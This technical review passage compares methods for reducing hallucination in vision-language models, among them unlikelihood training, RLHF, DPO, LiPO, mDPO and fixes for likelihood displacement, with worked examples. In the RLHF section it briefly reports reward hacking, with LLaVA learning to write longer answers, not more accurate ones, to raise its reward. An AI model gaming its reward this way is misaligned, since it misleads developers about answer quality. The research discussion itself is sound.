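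These values also depend on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. Wei and colleagues divide rewards "by their maximum values", but do not specify whether this means the highest possible score, the highest in the dataset or the highest in the dialogue. For GPT-4o's scores the choice makes little difference, because the best captions score close to 10 anyway. For the rule-based scores it makes a great difference. Suppose the best caption in a dialogue scores 0.60, the worst scores 0.35, and the highest score in the dataset is 0.80:

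| Rewards divided by | p* of the worst caption | p* of the best caption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score, 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Highest in the dataset, 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Highest in the dialogue, 0.60 | 0.12 | 1 |

In the first two cases, training would penalise most tokens even in the caption the model is supposed to imitate. Only the last would have the effect Wei and colleagues intend, which is some reason to think they used it. But their wording fits the dataset's maximum at least as well.

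### Why training stops short of these values

If training reached the balance points, the model could hardly write. "Edge" follows "the water's" almost automatically, and a model that gave it a probability of 0.09 in poor captions would usually write something else. Short training and a low learning rate are the main reasons this doesn't happen. The model makes only one pass through the dialogues, in fewer than 1,400 small updates, so it moves only part of the way toward the balance points.

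The model also uses the same parameters for all tokens and images, so an update that makes "birds" less likely in one beach caption affects other captions too. Good captions that mention real birds have the opposite effect, making the word more likely. If a token appears equally often in the same context in captions with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, its balance point is set by the average σ of 0.75 and is 0.23. This is higher than 0.09 but still far too low for a routine word, so sharing parameters would not be enough to prevent a much longer training run from damaging ordinary language.

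The probabilities of different tokens at the same position also affect each other, because they must add up to one. Suppose the model can continue the beach caption only with "birds" or "waves", and the data contain one caption of each kind, with σ = 0.5 for "birds" and σ = 1 for "waves". The separate balance points are 0.09 and 1, which add up to more than one. The best compromise is 0.08 for "birds" and 0.92 for "waves", so lowering the probability of the bad caption raises that of the good one.

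Unlike plain unlikelihood training, the dialogues give the model a replacement for the poor caption, but only indirectly. In a multi-turn dialogue, the good caption follows the poor one and the feedback, so the model learns it in a different context from the opening question. At the first turn, the model learns only that the poor caption is unwanted. To give a better first answer, it has to carry over what it learned from later turns or from one-turn dialogues about other images.

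### Whole answers or single tokens

The calculations so far have treated p as the probability of one token. In the formula as printed, however, p(t) is the probability of the whole answer at turn t, which greatly changes the result. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of only about 2 in 10 billion.

The penalty on such an answer is log(1 − 0.0000000002), which is almost exactly zero. (In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the number in brackets rounds to 1, so the penalty is zero.) The gradient vanishes too. If P is the probability of the whole answer, the combined objective changes with log P at the rate

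σ − α(1 − σ)P/(1 − P).

With σ = 0.5 and α = 10, the first part is 0.5 and the second is about one billionth, so the objective would reinforce the poor caption at half the usual strength. This would continue until the probability of the whole caption reached its balance point of 0.09. For a caption of 100 tokens, that means raising the average token probability from 0.8 to about 0.976. At 0.8 per token, only answers of ten tokens or fewer would be above the balance point and receive a net penalty, and the first Pepsi caption has about 70 words.

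So for long captions, the formula taken literally is just a reward-weighted likelihood, much like that of Qu and colleagues, and the value of α makes no practical difference. But Wei and colleagues report that α did matter, with the best results at 10, which suggests that their program applied the penalty in another way. The project announced a code release, but the paper gives only the formula, so readers have to infer how the penalty was applied from clues like this.

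The most likely form applies the objective to each token and adds up the results. Li and colleagues penalised contradictory replies this way. Wei and colleagues cite the work of Welleck and colleagues for the penalty, and even the sequence-level loss in that work is a sum over tokens. Programs for supervised fine-tuning also work with token probabilities, so it would be natural to add the penalty token by token.

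Alternatively, log P could be the average log-likelihood per token, as in *ORPO* (2024), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers and also uses 1 − P. If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.8, P is then 0.8 however long the answer is, and the penalty does not vanish.

If all tokens have the same probability, the token form and the average form give the same push, apart from a division by the length of the answer. They differ when some tokens are more certain than others. Take a beach caption with σ = 0.5 and an average probability of 0.8 by *ORPO*'s definition, in which "birds" has a probability of 0.67 and "edge", after "the water's", has 0.98. With α = 10, and leaving out the division by length, the pushes on the two logits are:

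| Where the objective applies | "birds" | "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Each token | −3.2 | −4.9 |
| Average over the answer | −6.4 | −0.4 |

The average form would put little penalty on the harmless "edge" and most of it on "birds". That is a clear advantage here, but only because "birds" is the less certain word. This form would push down a true but unusual word even harder. The token form instead pushes down near-certain words hardest, the problem that *Negative Self-Distillation* warns about with punctuation.

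The captions in the paper may show slight signs of such damage. In answers about three images, the trained model writes "enjoining" instead of "enjoying", as in a cat "enjoining the view". The word does not appear in the printed captions from the original LLaVA-1.5. A penalty on near-certain word pieces could cause this error, but three cases are weak evidence, and the researchers may have introduced the error when they copied the text.

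A more precise method would penalise only the words that are wrong. *Reasons to Reject?* (2023) tries to do this for text-only models. It compares how the model generates an answer with and without a written judgment of that answer, uses the difference to find the faulty content, and applies unlikelihood training to that content and ordinary likelihood training to the rest. Wei and colleagues already have the necessary judgments for many of their captions, since GPT-4o's reasons often name the invented objects. But their penalty on a faulty caption uses only the score, so "birds" and "umbrella" get the same σ. They argue that GPT-4o's feedback guides learning down to the level of objects or even tokens. It may do so for the next answer, because the model reads the feedback before writing that answer.

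## Preference-based fine-tuning against hallucination

Reflective unlikelihood training needs a numerical score for every caption, such as 7 out of 10, and these scores are useful only if the judge applies the same scale to every image. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, and preference-based fine-tuning uses only that choice. For example, if one caption of a beach photo correctly mentions waves and another invents birds, the first is the preferred answer and the second is the dispreferred one. Training then raises the likelihood of the preferred caption relative to the dispreferred one.

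### RLHF and the first multimodal attempt

RLHF starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues applied it to multimodal models with LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first of its kind.

To collect comparisons, the researchers first had the fine-tuned model write alternative versions of the last answer in 10,000 conversations about images. Crowd workers then compared two versions and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, considering helpfulness only when the two tied on hallucinations. The comparisons cost about $3,000.

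These choices then served to train a reward model, a copy of the multimodal model whose last layer produces a single number, r, for a whole answer. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

If a is the preferred answer, the loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)). Suppose the caption with waves gets a reward of 2 and the caption with birds gets 1. The predicted probability is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same loss, so the rewards have no absolute meaning.

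In the last step, the model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let p(y) be the likelihood of answer y under the model in training, and q(y) its likelihood under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β × KL(p, q), where KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) and both sums run over all possible answers.

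The first sum is the average reward of the model's own answers. The KL penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge, and β sets its weight. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained to score. It also makes the model less likely to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

It did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without giving better answers. The reward model had started from the same fine-tuned model, so it had similar visual weaknesses and sometimes missed hallucinations. LLaVA learned to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model facts to check against, such as five human-written captions for each COCO image. They also deducted reward for length and for wrong answers to questions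 with a known answer. In the results for the 7B model below, MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6, and LLaVA-Bench is GPT-4's general rating of answer quality.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model with added facts | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

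Ordinary RLHF with the larger reward model raised the general rating by seven points but left the hallucination score unchanged. The version with added facts gained 0.3 on a test of only 96 questions. Because this version also included the deductions, the captions may account for only part of the gain.

### From the KL objective to DPO

RLHF is cumbersome. Training LLaVA-RLHF required fitting four models into memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that PPO uses to predict rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

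Their derivation starts from the same objective, which for a given image and question is

Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y))].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z.

If we put this expression into the objective, the terms in q cancel and leave

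β log Z − β × KL(p, p*).

Z does not depend on p, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The best possible model is therefore p*.

To see what β does, treat the three words of the beach example as three complete answers, with a reward of 1 for "waves" and 0 for the others:

| Model | birds | waves | people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| p* with β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
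| p* with β = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| p* with β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

A smaller β gives the reward more influence. "Birds" and "people" have the same reward, so "birds" remains about seven times as likely as "people" for any β.

In practice nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss for a pair is then

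L = −log sigmoid(β log(p(a)/q(a)) − β log(p(b)/q(b))).

This is the DPO loss. It has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the reward is β log(p(y)/q(y)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Training uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model does not have to generate answers during training.

Writing R(y) for the implicit reward, the gradient with respect to the model's weights is

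∇L = −β × sigmoid(R(b) − R(a)) × [∇log p(a) − ∇log p(b)].

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the terms in square brackets raise the likelihood of the preferred answer and lower that of the dispreferred answer. The sigmoid factor makes these changes larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when p and q are identical. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text could degenerate.

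The constant β scales each update and also determines how far the likelihoods must move before the updates shrink. At β = 0.1, a common value in multimodal work, a lead of 2 requires a large change. With two 100-token answers, for example, each token of the preferred answer could become about 10% more probable and each token of the dispreferred answer about 10% less. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can also fall while both become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

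Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO model's.

### Ranked lists

A judge who has read several captions of the same image can rank them all. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, extended DPO to such lists. Each answer has a quality label ψ between 0 and 1 and a score s, which is the implicit reward from DPO. The version they recommend, LiPO-λ, minimises

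Σ w(i, j) log(1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))), where the sum runs over all pairs in which answer i has the higher label.

Because log(1 + exp(−u)) equals −log sigmoid(u), each term is a DPO loss multiplied by a weight:

w(i, j) = |2^ψ(i) − 2^ψ(j)| × |1/log(1 + rank(i)) − 1/log(1 + rank(j))|.

The rank is the answer's current position in the list sorted by the model's scores. With two answers and a constant weight, the formula reduces to DPO.

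Suppose three beach captions have labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the model already ranks them in that order. The pair of best and worst captions gets a weight of 0.39, the best and middle pair gets 0.24, and the middle and worst pair gets 0.02. The near-tie therefore has little influence, whereas DPO would treat it like any other pair.

Liu and colleagues trained text-only models on lists of eight answers. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. LiPO-λ won 68.3% of these comparisons on summaries and 47.9% on dialogue, while DPO, trained on all pairs from the same lists, won 67.1% and 44.8%. The difference was larger with human raters, who chose the LiPO-λ summary as the best of three 40% of the time and the DPO summary 19%.

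They also tried fitting each answer's label separately, with the loss

−[ψ log sigmoid(s) + (1 − ψ) log(1 − sigmoid(s))].

This has the same form as the reflective unlikelihood objective with α = 1, except that sigmoid(s) replaces the probability p. It did much worse than DPO, winning 49.3% of comparisons on summaries and 25.7% on dialogue. That is some evidence against judging answers one at a time, but only weak evidence against reflective unlikelihood training, because sigmoid(s) measures how far an answer's likelihood has moved from the reference model, not the likelihood itself. Wei and colleagues later used both DPO and LiPO as baselines for their method.

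### Correcting the words and using the image

Long captions are hard to rank because they can contain different kinds of errors. For example, one may invent birds while another gets the colour of the umbrella wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues found that annotators usually disagreed about which of two such captions was better. Instead of ranking answers, they asked annotators to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of about 1,400 answers. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects. Each corrected answer is then used as the preferred answer, with the original as the dispreferred one.

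The two versions differ in only a few words. In the beach caption, everything before "birds" is the same in both, so those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. Yu, Yao and colleagues increase the focus on the corrections by replacing the log-likelihood of an answer with a weighted average:

(1/N) [Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ Σ log p over corrected tokens].

Here γ is greater than 1, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. In a 20-token caption with one corrected token, setting γ to 5 raises that token's share of the weight from 5% to 21%.

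In human evaluation, the share of answers with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% for the starting model (about 49 of 146 answers) to 21.9% (about 32). The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections do not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also trained the model on human-labelled visual questions and stopped cropping the training images at random, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions.

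Even with good preference pairs, a model may learn the preference without using the image. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. The model could apparently identify the better answer from the question and the wording of the answers alone.

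Their method, mDPO, adds two losses to ordinary DPO. One keeps the question and the preferred answer a the same and compares two images, the original and a random crop of less than 20% of it:

−log sigmoid(β log(p(a | original)/q(a | original)) − β log(p(a | crop)/q(a | crop))).

Since the text is the same on both sides, the model can reduce this loss only by using the image. The other addition, the reward anchor, is −log sigmoid(β log(p(a)/q(a)) − δ), where δ is normally 0. It pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer above its level in the reference model, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

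The results below include CHAIRs on Object HalBench, a set of 300 COCO images. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, coverage is the share of labelled objects that the model mentions, which is similar to recall.

| Model | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | CHAIRs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
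| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Ordinary DPO increased LLaVA's hallucinations on MMHal-Bench. Some of Bunny's improvement with mDPO may come from mentioning fewer objects, since its coverage fell by eight points. Mentioning fewer objects does not explain LLaVA's improvement in CHAIRs, because LLaVA's coverage hardly changed.

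### Pairs from the model itself

In many preference datasets, the preferred answers come from people or from a stronger model such as GPT-4V. Recent studies have found that training works better with on-policy data, in which the model being trained writes both the preferred and the rejected answer.

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of correcting descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first, GPT-4V corrected them. In the second, object detectors and two larger multimodal models checked the objects, attributes and relations, and LLaVA used the findings to rewrite its own text, with up to three attempts to produce a version that passed a further check. LLaVA assigned GPT-4V's corrections a clearly lower average log-likelihood per token than its original text, but assigned its own corrections about the same average as the original.

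After DPO on 5,200 pairs, CHAIRs fell from 51.4% to 38.4% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% with LLaVA's own. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of on-policy data, because LLaVA was given the detectors' findings and GPT-4V apparently was not. LLaVA's descriptions became less complete, with AMBER coverage falling from 50.5% to 40.8%. The 13B model's score on MME, a general test of perception, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, with the largest loss in reading text.

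Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote five answers to each question, and a classifier that could see the correct answer picked one without hallucinations as the preferred answer and one with them as the rejected answer. For comparison, the researchers replaced only the preferred answers with the correct answers from the dataset.

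| Source of preferred answers | CHAIRs | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13.7% | 34% |
| The dataset | 24.3% | 48% |

Yu, Xu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that p* only reweights the reference model, so an answer that the reference model would almost never write stays rare after training. This holds only if the weight exp(r/β) is moderate. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000.

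They also argue that training on outside answers leaves the model's most probable hallucination in place. This can happen when the dispreferred answer comes from outside, because lowering the probability of a rare token mostly raises that of the most probable one. But in their experiment the dispreferred answers came from the model in both cases, so this can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation would be that two answers by the same model differ mainly in their facts, while an outside answer also differs in style, and the model may learn the style instead. Yu, Yao and colleagues made a similar argument in favour of corrections.

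Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, help the model write better answers of its own. The model describes an image several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A judge model then lists the objects that appear in both the original and the generated pictures. The model writes new descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the most and least accurate as a preference pair. Nam and Jeong then use DPO to train the model on these pairs without the hint.

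For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with a hallucination on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 4.0%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 5.3%. On 300 images, that is about 12 descriptions against 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The main comparison does not include coverage, so some of the fall from 51.3% may come from less complete descriptions. But accuracy on MMVP, a benchmark of visual questions, also rose from 23.3% to 30.6%, which less complete descriptions would not explain.

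### Questions with false premises

Khayatan and colleagues designed HalluVL-DPO to make models reject false premises, as when a user asks "What colour are the birds?" about an image with no birds. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 20,000 preference pairs each, drawn from larger datasets in which much of the content came from each model's own answers. For some pairs, the model answered once with a correct hint about the image and once with a misleading one. For others, the researchers inserted a false opening into a description and let the model continue. A language model then gave each pair a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how clearly the answers differed, and training multiplied the pair's DPO loss by this weight.

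| Model | False premises rejected | Questions with true premises answered correctly | Present objects recognised | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.9% | 100% | 94.9% | 53.0% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 84.7% | 72.4% | 84.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 37.8% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 82.8% | 69.6% | 92.0% | 19.4% |

The improvement on false premises is very large, but both models became worse at questions with true premises. A user who asks about the blue umbrella may now be told there isn't one, even when it is in the image. Khayatan and colleagues consider the greater caution worthwhile for safety-critical uses, where inventing an object is worse than missing one. It seems less clearly worthwhile for an assistant that mostly gets questions with true premises.

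The choice of pairs mattered more than the weights, since LLaVA already rejected 83.5% of false premises with all pairs weighted equally. SENTINEL, another DPO method, targets hallucinated sentences in descriptions. It lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs to 9.0%, but the model still rejected only 4.8% of false premises. So a model can learn to describe images more accurately without learning to reject false premises.

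This study also somewhat supports using on-policy data. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 83% of false premises after training on its own pairs, compared with about 72% after training on pairs made with LLaVA.

### Judges and reference models

Preference training needs two answers to each question, a reliable judgement of which is better and, in RLHF and DPO, a reference model. The two answers must also differ in whether they contain hallucinations. Yu, Xu and colleagues normally discarded a question if all five answers contained hallucinations or none did. When they kept these questions, the training set nearly doubled in size, but the share of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations rose from 34% to 65%, slightly above the 61% of the original LLaVA. For example, if two captions both mention birds that aren't in the image, preferring the better one still teaches the model to invent birds.

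Judging hallucinations is also difficult. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect them on MMHal-Bench because the benchmark's text annotations do not cover everything in the images. They used human judges instead. On-policy methods still rely on outside judges. Nam and Jeong's default judge has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the smaller model they train, and Lim and colleagues use several separate models to check LLaVA's claims.

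The reference model adds some computation because the DPO loss uses the likelihood that model assigns to each answer. Developers can compute these likelihoods once for a fixed set of pairs, but have to compute more whenever they collect new ones. The benefit is that the loss measures every change against the starting model. Reflective unlikelihood training has no such comparison and relies on brief, gentle training instead.

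## Penalising an answer versus ranking two answers

Unlikelihood training and DPO both make a bad answer less likely, but they differ in what they do to the other answers. Suppose the model can finish its beach description in only three ways: A correctly mentions waves, B invents birds and C invents people. Training can change each answer's logit without affecting the other two. Annotators have marked A as good and B as bad, but have not reviewed C.

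### Three possible answers

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A step of size 1 on the unlikelihood loss for B lowers B's logit by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.2 and C's by 0.3. C gains more than A only because it was more probable to begin with. After the step, C, which is also a hallucination, is the most probable answer, at 0.43.

Adding a likelihood term on A changes this. Together, the two terms push the logits by (+1, −1, 0), the same direction as DPO. The DPO gradient subtracts the gradient of log p(B) from that of log p(A), and with independent logits the result points along (+1, −1, 0) whatever the probabilities. β and the sigmoid factor affect only its size.

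The match depends on B having a probability of 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the two methods part ways:

| Push on the logits of A, B and C | From 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | From 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on B | +0.20, −0.50, +0.30 | +0.07, −0.10, +0.03 |
| Likelihood of A | +0.80, −0.50, −0.30 | +0.40, −0.10, −0.30 |
| Both terms | +1, −1, 0 | +0.47, −0.20, −0.27 |
| DPO (direction only) | +1, −1, 0 | +1, −1, 0 |

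In the last column, the combined loss pushes hardest against C, which is now A's main rival, while DPO keeps pushing against B, which is already rare. Under DPO, C's logit does not change, though C loses some probability as A gains. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in its pairs.

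The combined loss looks more sensible here because C is false. If C were instead a second correct caption that nobody had labelled, the likelihood term would lower its logit just as much, while DPO would leave it unchanged.

### How a preferred answer can lose probability

If each answer had its own independent logit, DPO could only make the preferred answer more likely. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, A's log-likelihood would rise at a rate proportional to 1 − p(A) + p(B), which is never negative. Real models instead compute one vector for the context, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, to this shared structure.

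If each of the three answers is a single token and training changes only the context vector, a DPO step moves that vector in the direction of A's vector minus B's. If A's vector is (2, 0), B's is (2, 1) and C's is (0, −1), this difference is (0, −1). A step of size 1 then leaves A's logit unchanged, lowers B's by 1 and raises C's by 1. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56.

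Both labelled answers have become less likely, and the unlabelled hallucination, C, is now more likely than either. Yet A is now 16 times as likely as B, up from 6 times, so the DPO loss (with β = 1) falls from 0.69 to 0.31. This happens because A and B are alike, so subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, and the remainder may have more in common with C than with A.

The same change has the opposite effect on the likelihood-plus-penalty loss, −log p(A) − log(1 − p(B)), which rises from 0.62 to 0.91 because it directly includes the drop in p(A). But if the penalty has ten times the weight, the loss falls from 1.56 to 1.14, so training with a heavy enough penalty can also make the good answer less likely.

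In long answers, once two captions diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so training lowers the probability of a word in the dispreferred caption without directly raising that of the right word at that position. Most of the freed probability goes to the word that was already most likely, and other words can lose probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

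Suppose that at one position the model's top choice is false and has a probability of 0.70, while the correct word has 0.25 and the penalised word 0.05. A gradient ascent step of size 1 against the penalised word raises the top choice to 0.81 and lowers the correct word to 0.18. The unlikelihood loss would barely change either probability, because its gradient shrinks as the penalised word becomes less probable. DPO applies gradient ascent to the dispreferred answer, scaled by a factor for the whole pair that does not shrink just because one word is improbable. Ren and Sutherland find that squeezing is worst when the penalised answer is already improbable, which is where the unlikelihood loss has the smallest gradient. Dispreferred answers written by people or by other models are often improbable under the model being trained.

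### How much displacement occurs

Razin and colleagues started with the simplest case, training each model with DPO on one prompt with two single-token answers, one preferred and the other dispreferred. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
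|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants, also " No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", also "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", also "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and variants |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, many of the outputs that gained probability mean the opposite of what the developers wanted.

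The effect also appeared in realistic training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never". The model had written both answers itself, so on-policy data, which helped in several of the hallucination experiments, does not always prevent displacement.

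Ren and Sutherland tracked a wider range of answers in text models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred answers, the dispreferred answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The average log-likelihood of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a faster rise than supervised fine-tuning produced for its own training answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test questions as well as on training pairs.

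For multimodal models, the main evidence comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*. When they trained InternVL3-14B with ordinary DPO on about 320,000 preference pairs, its POPE score fell from 88.5 to 86.9. They attribute this to good and bad captions sharing many correct words, so that penalising the bad caption also makes the model less confident about what the image shows.

Two findings weaken this explanation. Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two answers predicted displacement, but similarity of wording did not. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose at first and then declined to about +2. Because this value is positive, the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model, which is a milder effect than displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.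 DPO did make this model worse at recognising objects, but displacement may not be the reason.

### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy is to choose different pairs. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all positions of an answer, giving S(a) for the preferred answer and S(b) for the dispreferred one, and compute

S(a) · S(b) − |S(a)|².

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answer also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. mDPO's reward anchor works on a similar principle.

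This advice seems to conflict with RLHF-V, which pairs each caption with a lightly corrected copy. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because captions with nearly the same wording don't necessarily have a high CHES score. Still, a developer who wants each pair to isolate one false object can't simply choose answers that differ as much as possible.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred answers before DPO. The dispreferred answers are then no longer improbable when DPO starts lowering their probability, so the squeezing is weaker. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one prepared in the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

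Huang and colleagues instead ease the penalty once the two answers are far enough apart. With R for the implicit reward, their loss is

−log sigmoid(R(a) − k × R(b)), where k = (R(a) − target)/R(b), limited to values between 0 and 1.

Training treats k as a constant when it computes the gradient. The target is 0.1 times the combined length of the two answers in tokens, so for two 100-token captions it is 20. If R(a) is 10 and R(b) is −20, the margin of 30 exceeds the target and k is 0.5, which halves the push against the dispreferred caption relative to the push for the preferred one. In the experiments, k stays at 0.3 or above, so the penalty never stops completely. The POPE score rose from 88.5 before training to 89.2. DPO-Shift, an older and simpler fix, reached 89.0 on the same model, but only 86.9 against 89.3 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

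*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser and keeps the preference pairs as they are. The modified optimiser favours solutions where the loss stays low under small changes to the logits. According to the paper, this reduces squeezing.

### Levels and margins

DPO measures the margin between two answers, R(A) − R(B). If 90% of judges prefer A to B, DPO stops increasing the margin when sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)) reaches 0.9, at a margin of 2.2. If every label favours A, the gradient keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Neither case determines how likely A or B should be.

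Suppose A is a GPT-4V caption whose log-likelihood under LLaVA is 30 lower than that of LLaVA's own caption, B. With β = 0.1, the margin reaches 2 when this gap has shrunk to 10. B is then still about 22,000 times as likely as A, but the sigmoid factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. This happens because DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, which strongly favoured B.

A penalty can stop at a level of likelihood instead. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, build such a level into DPO by multiplying the dispreferred answer's log-ratio by

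sigmoid((average log-likelihood per token of b − floor)/τ).

This weight is 0.5 when the average log-likelihood equals the floor and approaches zero well below it, regardless of the preferred answer's likelihood. An earlier fine-tuning stage uses a penalty of λ × max(0, C + log p(b)). This penalty pushes a bad answer's probability down while it is above exp(−C) and has no effect below that, contrary to the paper's description of it as keeping bad answers from becoming too unlikely. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method raised the CIDEr score for COCO captions to 142.6, compared with 136.9 for DPO. CIDEr can reward invented objects, so the gain is not evidence of fewer hallucinations.

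Reward-weighted unlikelihood is a level-based method, since each caption's score sets the probability at which reward and penalty balance. It uses more of the judge's information than DPO does. DPO treats a pair of captions scored 9 and 5 the same as a pair scored 9 and 8, whereas reward-weighted unlikelihood penalises the caption scored 5 much more heavily than the one scored 8. The drawback is that it is sensitive to how generous the judge is. If a lenient judge gives two captions 6 and 10 instead of 5 and 9, DPO's training doesn't change, but the balance points for reward-weighted unlikelihood with α = 10 move from 0.09 and 0.47 to 0.13 and 1.

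Unlikelihood training penalises each answer on its own, so it also doesn't need pairs. If every caption of an image invents objects, it can penalise them all, whereas DPO can only rank one hallucinated caption above another. Wei and colleagues don't use this advantage, because their filter keeps only images that also have a good caption.

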